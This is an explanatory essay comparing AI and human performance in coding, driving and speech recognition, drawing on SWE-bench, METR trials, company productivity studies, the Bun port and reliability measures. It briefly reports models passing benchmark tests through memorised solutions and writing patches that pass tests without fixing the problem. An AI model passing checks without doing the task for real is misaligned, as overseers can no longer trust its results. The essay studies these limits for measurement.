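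In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that human programmers had checked for clarity and fair tests. By November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of them. Better models explain only part of the rise from 1.96%. The 500 problems are cleaner than the original set, and early models had to write a fix in one attempt, while later ones could open files, run the tests and try again.

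Near saturation on SWE-bench is also limited evidence of progress on long tasks, because most of its problems are short. The programmers who checked the problems estimated that 455 of the 500 would take an engineer less than an hour. A model with a five-hour horizon should solve most of them, so the two measures agree. SWE-bench also has no timed human baseline. Each problem was solved once by a person, usually one who knew the project, but nobody has published a score for a fresh group of programmers on the whole set.

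In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which is hard to avoid when the problems and their solutions are public.

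Bad tests lower scores by rejecting correct repairs, while memorized solutions raise them because a model can pass even if it could not have worked out the repair. A model that scores above about 84% must be passing some of the bad tests, either by luck or because it has memorized what they require, so the last few points on the leaderboard are the least informative. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and found faults there. Neither benchmark measures whether a maintainer would accept the repair, which is a stricter standard than passing the tests.

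### Longer tasks and real ones

METR has responded by changing what it tests. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) used five selected tasks over ten working days, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of work. According to press coverage of the update, summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially while judgement lagged behind coding.

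In one new task, a model has to design a test for other AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is progress, but it has no obvious unit, so it can't be counted in doublings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* instead looks at tasks that the company's own researchers give to coding agents. The share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

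These rates are well below what METR's tasks would suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 was released eight months before OpenAI's latest figures, and a curve through its two horizons gives about a 70% chance of success on a three-hour task and 60% on a six-hour one. Naam makes the same comparison at 80% reliability and estimates that the horizon on real in-house tasks is about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

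Those multiples are less certain than the success rates behind them. Naam's benchmark figures are projections from a general index of AI ability, because METR has no reliable time horizon for the newest models. The human baseline probably differs too. Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long their own staff would need, as seems likely, that could explain a factor of ten. Messier tasks and other differences would then account for the remaining factor of three or four.

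## How does AI-written software fare in real projects?

AI coding tools help less in real projects than benchmark scores suggest. Open-source maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that pass their projects' tests. Developers who adopt the tools write several times as much code but release only about 30% more software. The capability gap has narrowed most in writing code and much less in related work, such as maintaining old code and deciding what to build.

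### Would a maintainer accept the repair?

In a real project, a repair has to do more than pass the tests that SWE-bench requires. It usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the main code. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed AI-written repairs as they would any other pull request.

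The maintainers judged 296 patches written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though many of the rejected ones were close. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

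The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the problem and others for breaking something else. They rejected many working patches because the code was badly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra patches that passed were too poorly written to accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, while GPT-5 wrote clearly lower-quality code than the Claude models.

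METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in about 16% of the benchmark. Both findings can be true, because a problem can have an overly strict test but no valid patch for it to reject. But 27 problems is a small sample, and if overly strict tests rejected more valid patches than METR found, the true gap would be somewhat smaller.

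The main limitation is that the agents got one attempt and no chance to revise, while the human patches were finished versions. A reviewer's comment might have been enough for an agent to fix a style problem, and METR does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. But METR also made the task easier for them by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

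It is also unclear from the study whether the gap is closing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that led the field at release. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and much stronger ones have been released since.

### Do developers finish sooner?

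In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The trial included 16 developers and 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits' tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

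METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. If AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, it saves 20% overall. But a trial would measure no saving if the developer left those four tasks out of it.

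METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. Others never finished tasks they had to do without AI, including one who completed none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the trial further understated the time AI saved.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but does not say by how much. The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value it, but is weaker evidence that it saves them time, since METR found in its first trial that developers' own estimates of their speed can be quite unreliable.

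### A year at one company

Studies that use company records do not need to recruit volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits.

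The company reached the target in the tenth month. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31. The study's headline figure is a 2.09-fold increase in the pull requests each active developer wrote, merged or not, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

Some of the increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's part, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains since adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI very likely raised output at this company, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

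Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, in which experienced developers working on established projects were slower with AI.

The extra code put pressure on reviewers. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

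| Pull requests at the company | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Quality did not visibly decline. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes after merging them, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by bug fixes than by new features. But these checks would miss undiscovered security holes, or code that will be hard to change in two years.

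AI-assisted changes get little review in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### From code to released software

Code in a merged pull request still has to be released before people can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI at each stage from writing code to releasing it, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared the two over the following 30 weeks.

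| Stage | Output with AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures add up the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves. The first row is probably the least meaningful, since AI agents tend to write wordier code than people do.

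Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. At each stage, someone has to combine the output of the stage before with their own effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one can more easily replace the other. The study's estimate is 0.25. If the two inputs count equally, which is a simplification, a stage's output Y depends on the incoming code X and the human effort H as follows:

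$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

With X and H both starting at 1, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. In this model, faster code writing soon stops helping unless review, testing and release speed up too.

The developers were not randomly assigned, and people may adopt a tool just as a busy period starts. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, which packages software, had an effect of about 23%. Even if that whole effect were an artefact of the method, most of the rise in commits with AI would remain. The 20% rise in releases among developers using agents that work alongside them is less certain. It came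 mainly from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the effect was close to zero for the other two tools measured.

The two studies differ on why the gains grow over time. At the company in He's study, output rose as developers gained experience with AI, but the data could not separate the effect of experience from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues think the models matter more. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain levelled off for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change, showed no such rise. This comparison suggests that better models matter more, but it is a weak test of whether practice helps with agents, because autocomplete takes little practice to use.

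Demirer and colleagues also checked app marketplaces. New apps increased sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of the apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be greater.

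### Half a million lines in eleven days

The port of Bun shows how much AI can do when the conditions are right. Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and it consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind Bun's crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did this in eleven days in May 2026, using up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time:

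1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two looked for mistakes and another corrected them.
3. The agents then translated the rest. At first they interfered with one another's work, and Sumner had to ban certain commands.
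4. The translation took about two days, but nothing compiled, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* recounts. Fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours.
5. The agents worked through the failing tests. In the first two days of full test runs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six platforms.

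Sumner supervised the agents for most of the eleven days. He read their output, and when something went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He also read much of the new code alongside the old, but one person could not check all of the million lines added. The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

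He has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. But the new version works. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, which indicates that the program was already running on the port.

Few projects are this well suited to AI. The old program defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide on features. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun and could recognise a bad translation.

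Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke. In one case, a line of code both checked a condition and did necessary work. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the version that users receive, which broke a feature that updates web pages as developers edit them. The Rust code looked almost identical to the Zig code, and it worked in the version used for debugging. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19 regressions.

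The release took much longer than the translation. Bun (2026) published version 1.4 on 20 August, more than three months after the merge, although that version also contained many new features. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time user, complains that Sumner first promised the release for 7 July. He also counts more than 5,000 open pull requests on the project, and 15,800 commits by its bot in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner. The backlog fits the pattern at He's company, where AI produced changes faster than people could review them.

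### Why a share of code is not a share of work

AI companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the company's code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and concerns the company's own product. Elsewhere the share varies widely. At He's company, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written by April 2026. In early 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4%.

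AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work. If AI had done 90% of the work at He's company, people working the same hours could have produced about ten times as much, but they produced about twice as much. A count of code leaves out the time developers spend finding out what users need, explaining tasks to the AI and checking the results.

Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a developer's week, and AI does 90% of that coding without using any of the developer's time. AI then does 36% of the work. A person still has to do the remaining 64%, so output can rise to at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times what it was.

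Measuring output by lines of code also rewards volume. The Bun port added a million lines. When Claude Code switched to it, startup became 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed," Sumner writes. That is a success for a port, but it shows that the number of lines is a poor measure of what users gain.

### Which parts of the job have narrowed most?

No study has compared people and machines on every part of a developer's job, so any ranking of the gaps is partly a judgement. The gap has clearly narrowed most in writing code. Agents given a clear description and good tests now write working code far faster than people can, though a maintainer may still want it tidied up.

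The gap in code review was probably the next to narrow. AI reviewers caught serious memory errors in the Bun port before the merge, and at He's company they took over much of the checking without a visible rise in reverted changes. But no test has yet given human and AI reviewers the same code with known faults, so it is unclear whether AI reviewers are as good as people or whether the faults they miss have yet to appear.

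Progress in specifying exactly what software should do depends on the task. When a failure can be detected automatically, little else needs to be specified. For example, Bun's team continuously runs a program that feeds the software unusual input. When something breaks, Claude writes a test that reproduces the fault and proposes a fix, which a person reviews. But maintainers haven't written down many of their projects' standards, which helps explain why they rejected AI patches that worked.

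The gap has narrowed less for maintaining old code. The gain at He's company was small in its older repositories, and METR's only clear result on mature projects, from early 2025, was that AI tools slowed developers down. Better models may have changed this since. But it takes years to find out whether code is easy to maintain, and agents have been writing large amounts of it for little more than a year.

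The gap between AI and humans has probably narrowed least in deciding what to build. This skill has no benchmark or human baseline, and the closest thing to a test is whether people use the resulting software. So far, AI has helped developers publish more apps, but it has not increased the total use of new apps.

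## Can the three gaps be put on one scale?

The three gaps can only partly be put on one scale. METR's time horizon suits software and can be extended to driving, but an hour means something different in each field. Speech recognition barely fits the scale. The ratio of machine errors to human errors applies to all three, but it requires a human error rate on the same task, and nobody has a good one for software.

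### Nine benchmarks in human time

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the broadest attempt at a common scale. It estimates how long people need for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks and calculates 50% horizons from published scores.

In early 2025, the horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's supervised driving system doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

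At one doubling every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to about two years of progress. Part of the gap may also have come from poor mouse control. In a sample of failures on one computer-use test, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place.

Most of the published scores were single percentages for a whole benchmark. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own software tasks, then found the horizon that would produce the score. On its own tasks, this shortcut gave results within a factor of two of the full method.

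The human times are rougher. For one mathematics benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems, and for a set of coding puzzles he estimated times from his memory of practising for job interviews, so a twofold or threefold difference between fields means little. METR also suspects that people build benchmarks where they expect progress within months, which would tilt the comparison towards fast-moving fields.

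In September 2026, METR's main page on time horizons still relied on the July 2025 study for fields outside software. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) also reports a horizon for one physical task, making coffee, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes.

### Turning miles into hours

Driving needed its own method. METR took the average distance between disengagements from a website that collects Tesla owners' drives. It gave city and highway miles equal weight, assumed speeds of 30 mph and 60 mph, and treated an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If failures come at random, on average once every m hours, the formula used earlier for fatal crashes gives the chance of driving for t hours without one:

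$$S(t) = e^{-t/m}$$

This falls to one half when t = m ln 2, or about 0.69m. The hypothetical system from the earlier discussion of disengagements needs help every 38 miles when half its miles are in cities. At the assumed speeds, that is every 58 minutes, so its horizon is 40 minutes.

The 20-month doubling time seems sensitive to data processing. *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary version of the study, reported a sixfold improvement in three years, equivalent to a doubling every 14 months. The owners' choice of roads, discussed earlier, can also distort the doubling time.

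METR considers the lack of data on Waymo a bigger problem, because Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo publishes crash data but not the disengagement data that the method needs. In the discussion of the preliminary version, Kwa rejected the often-quoted figure of 17,000 miles per disengagement because it came without a precise definition. Taken at face value, it would give Waymo a horizon of about 390 hours at 30 mph. AMCI's 2024 test drives, which had an intervention every 13 miles, would give Tesla 18 minutes. The two figures rest on different counting rules, so the true ratio may be nowhere near the 1,300 they imply, but Tesla's trend is clearly a poor guide to how fast the best driverless cars have improved.

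### What a 34,500-hour horizon means

The same formula converts crash rates into 50% horizons. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. Driving that far at 30 mph takes about 8,840 hours, and multiplying by ln 2 gives a horizon of about 6,100 hours. Waymo's rate of 0.67 gives a horizon of 34,500 hours.

| What counts as a failure | Who drives | Miles per failure | 50% horizon at 30 mph |
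|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Tesla, supervised (2024) | 13 | 18 minutes |
| Disengagement | Waymo, with a safety driver (2022) | 17,000 | 390 hours |
| Injury crash | People | 265,000 | 6,100 hours |
| Injury crash | Waymo, driverless | 1.5 million | 34,500 hours |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | People | 4.8 million | 110,000 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour horizon in software is far shorter than these figures, but a horizon depends mostly on what counts as a failure. The same human driving has a horizon of 6,100 hours if minor injuries count as failures and 110,000 hours if they don't.

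The driving hours also cover thousands of separate trips, which METR's rule would count as many short tasks. Driving is a short task that people do extremely reliably. On a ten-mile trip lasting 20 minutes, people avoid an injury crash 99.996% of the time and Waymo's cars 99.9993%. A curve drawn through the task lengths at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% and 80% of the time gives it a success rate of about 89% on a 20-minute software task.

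Comparing horizons at a higher success rate would suit driving better but make the software figures guesswork. At 99%, a human driver's horizon is 89 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, a formula from METR (2026) for converting between success rates gives about 19 seconds. Ord leans towards another curve in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which fits METR's data almost as well and makes the 99% horizon about a twentieth as long. METR estimates that measuring the 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

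### How reliable are people at software?

Waymo's figure of 34,500 hours is meaningful because we can compare it with the human figure of 6,100 hours. The twelve-hour software horizon needs a similar human baseline, but METR's data on human success rates are weak.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, reads METR's chart as showing that people succeeded on about half of tasks that take 1.5 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* estimates from METR's fitted curve that people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks and 3% of month-long ones. So people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours in software and 6,100 hours in driving, but this doesn't mean they are 4,000 times better at driving.

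METR gives these human success rates little weight because many people failed through lack of effort or relevant expertise. The rates may still matter for the comparison, because human success seems to fall more slowly than AI success as tasks get longer. If a person and a model had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different horizon, the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human participants. For GPT-5 this was about 4.5 hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours on METR's older tasks. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months. Some of the faster growth comes from how the human-relative horizon is defined, as the point where the model's reliability curve crosses the humans'.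 When the two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model moves that point a long way.

### Speech and the error-halving time

Time horizons work only where longer tasks are harder, and longer recordings probably aren't harder to transcribe. If the speakers and the sound stay the same, a recogniser that gets 5% of words wrong in the first minute should get about 5% wrong in the sixtieth. Whisper Large v3 Turbo has a higher error rate on the leaderboard's long recordings than on its short clips, but the two sets contain different kinds of speech.

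A horizon that counts any wrong word as a failure is useless. If errors fall at random, Microsoft's 2016 system, with its 5.8% error rate, had an even chance of transcribing about 12 words without a mistake, which is less than five seconds of speech at 150 words a minute. Microsoft's professional transcribers would have managed 11 words.

METR had a similar problem with questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but the longest video in the test lasted an hour. METR left such benchmarks out of its main analysis, excluding any where doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models.

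For speech, the time in which the error rate halves is a better measure of progress. If errors fall from E₀ to E₁ over T years, the halving time is

$$H = \frac{T \ln 2}{\ln(E_0/E_1)}$$

The machine error rate on Switchboard fell from 43% in Lippmann's 1997 review to 5.1% in Microsoft's 2017 announcement. That is about three halvings in 20 years, or one every 6.5 years. This figure is rough because the two systems probably did not transcribe the same calls.

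Progress was also uneven. The error rate more than halved in only a few years, from 14% to 5.8%. Between Microsoft's 5.1% and the 4.39% that Faria and colleagues reported for an IBM system in 2022, it fell so slowly that halving it would take 23 years at that pace. But the IBM system's error rate was 2.72% when measured against their corrected transcripts, so much of the apparent slowdown comes from errors in the original transcripts.

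### Crashing waves or rising tides?

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT's FutureTech group prefer error-halving times for office work too. They found that AI improves on many tasks at once, like a rising tide, rather than mastering one narrow band of tasks after another, like a crashing wave.

The March 2026 version covered more than 3,000 text-based job tasks and 17,000 evaluations. The July revision has 6,648 tasks and 60,845 evaluations. The researchers had GPT-5 turn descriptions from a US government list of occupations into short scenarios. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words, and people with experience of the job scored each answer from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant the work was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits.

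Across all models, 60% of the answers reached that standard and 27% were better than an average worker's. The best models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success depended little on task length. If the success rate is 60%, making the task ten times as long lowers it by only 6.6 percentage points. The drop would be about 26 points with the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's software data.

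The same progress in the MIT data can be expressed as a failure rate that halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years or as a manageable task length that doubles every 2.7 months. Success falls so slowly with task length in these data that tasks would have to be about 43 times shorter to raise it from 60% to 70%. On the steeper METR curve, they would have to be only 2.6 times shorter. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates. Their revision also supports that choice, because the doubling time dropped from 3.8 months to 2.7 between the March and July versions, while the halving time changed little from the earlier 2.4 to 3.2 years.

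The MIT tasks should not have a time horizon under METR's exclusion rule, which requires the odds of failure to rise by at least 28% when task length doubles. For the MIT tasks, the odds rise by only about 8%. So the 2.7-month doubling time does not show that AI is improving faster in office work than in software.

The two groups disagree about how quickly a model's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 20% to 80%. With METR's typical slope and a doubling time of 131 days, the rise takes about 20 months, which is hardly a sudden wave. The MIT trend implies nearly eight years.

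The form of the tasks is a likelier cause than the choice of occupation, because the MIT curve is almost as flat for computing and mathematical jobs as for the rest. METR's agents have to produce a program that works, and one bad step can make the whole attempt fail. The MIT models only had to write a page or so that an experienced worker would accept. Workers said the computing and mathematical tasks took 20 hours on average, and 700 words are unlikely to replace 20 hours of programming.

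Errors in the workers' time estimates would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which they consider implausible. But METR's contractors and maintainers differed by about that much or more on the same repairs, so estimates from people with different backgrounds could be far apart.

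If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% at the minimal standard on most of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The figures cover only the written part of each job. In transport occupations, 66% of the answers were acceptable, but none involved driving.

Error-halving times put all three fields in the same unit:

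| What counts as an error | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words on Switchboard | 1997 to 2017 | 6.5 years |
| Disengagements of Tesla's supervised system, per mile | up to mid-2025 | 1.7 years |
| OpenAI's in-house tasks of two to four hours that needed human help | March to October 2026 | 1.1 years |
| Unacceptable answers to text-based job tasks | 2024 to 2025 | 2.2 to 2.8 years |

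Software has the shortest halving time and speech the longest, but the software figure covers only seven months, too short to establish a trend, and the speech figure is an average across two decades. Halving times also understate early progress, since a model that goes from solving 2% of problems to 50% has not quite halved its error rate.

### Measuring the distance from people

Halving times show how fast machines improve, but not how far they are from people. Our World in Data shows this distance on a scale with people at 0 and the first machine at −100. The scale includes Switchboard for speech and a set of short programming problems for code, but nothing for driving, and its data end in 2023.

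The scale's even spacing also makes the last part of a gap look easy to close. If the first machine has an error rate of 43% and people have one of 5.9%, a recogniser with a 14% error rate scores −22, as if it had closed nearly four fifths of the gap. Measured in halvings of the error rate, it has closed just over half.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to compare models with people at different levels of expertise. It used a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that ranks models and benchmarks on one scale of difficulty, and added groups of people as if they were models. Average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81.

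This ranking holds only for technical and scientific tests. When the researchers included common-sense tests, average people came out above the experts, because models find those tests hard and hardly any experts had taken them. Most groups also had only two to four human scores. None of the human scores came from speech, driving or programming tests, so none of the three fields can be placed on the ladder.

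AI Impacts, a research project, suggested measuring how long machines take to get from the weakest human performance to the best. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which adopted this measure, covers none of the three fields, but earlier figures allow rough estimates for two of them. On Switchboard, professional transcribers' error rates ranged from 5.9% to 5.1%, and Microsoft's system crossed that range between 2016 and 2017. On CallHome, the range was 11.3% to 6.8%, and IBM's system was still near the weaker end of the human range in 2017. In software, closing a 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would take 10 to 18 months at one doubling every 131 days. There is no such estimate for driving because nobody has a separate crash rate for the most careful drivers.

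The ratio of machine to human errors is still the most workable common scale. The table expresses this ratio in halvings, so a lead of 1 means the machine makes half as many errors as people. Both speech rows use Whisper Large v3 Turbo.

| Comparison | People | Machine | Machine's lead in halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in noise, against casual listeners | 14.4% of words | 5.9% | 1.3 |
| Religious radio, against careful transcribers | 2.57% of words | 5.14% | −1.0 |
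| Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 0.67 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, failures on METR's 1.5-hour tasks | about 50% | about 22% | 1.2 |

The software row is the least reliable. The machine's failure rate comes from a fitted curve, and the human rate includes people who gave up or lacked the right background. If well-motivated experts failed only 10% of these tasks, the model would go from 1.2 halvings ahead of humans to 1.1 behind.

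## Why do some gaps close faster than others?

Professional transcribers get about one word in twenty wrong on a telephone call, while human drivers have an injury crash on about one in 26,500 ten-mile trips. A machine therefore has to be far more reliable to match a driver than to match a transcriber, which explains much of the difference between the two fields. Researchers also point to how easily people can check the work, how much data is available, how easily a machine can practice, how many rare situations arise, and whether the task takes place in the physical world. Driving is at a disadvantage on nearly all of these factors, so it is hard to tell which matters most.

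### How reliable people are

Engineers count reliability in "nines", so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. *Humans are very reliable agents*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this idea to explain why driverless cars were still rare thirteen years after Google began work on them, while AI was improving quickly at text and images.

According to the essay, AI benchmarks measure average performance, but a driverless car has to match people's worst-case performance, which means making disastrous mistakes as rarely as they do. The best models read about 99.9% of the digits in a standard handwriting test correctly. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which is a reliability of 99.99999999%. The most reliable AI model the essay cites reached 99.997%.

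The figure of 100 decisions a mile is a guess. Readers of the essay objected that drivers make many more decisions than that and can correct most bad ones with the next. They also pointed out that engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars around human mistakes, so this design accounts for some of the ten nines.

Counting whole trips removes the need to guess. Human drivers complete 99.996% of ten-mile trips without an injury crash, which is between four and five nines. Human transcribers get just over 90% of words right, or just over one nine.

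Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls progress in driving a "march of nines". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. Around 2014, he had a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo, six years before the company opened driverless rides to the public. He thinks the Tesla team gained two or three nines in his five years there.

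This rule of thumb can be compared with the error-halving times in the previous section. One nine is about 3.3 halvings. Disengagements of Tesla's system halved every 1.7 years, so a nine would take about 5.6 years, two to three times as long as Karpathy's recollection implies. On Switchboard, machine errors took 20 years to fall by slightly less than one nine. By this measure speech recognition improved more slowly than driving, but it still caught up with people first because people make so many transcription errors.

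### Break-even reliability

A machine does not always have to match people before it is worth using. Break-even reliability is the success rate above which handing over a task saves money. Suppose a machine succeeds with probability p. Each success saves a wage w. A failure saves nothing, because somebody still has to do the work, and it also causes a loss L. Checking costs v every time. The average gain from delegating is

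$$pw - (1-p)L - v$$

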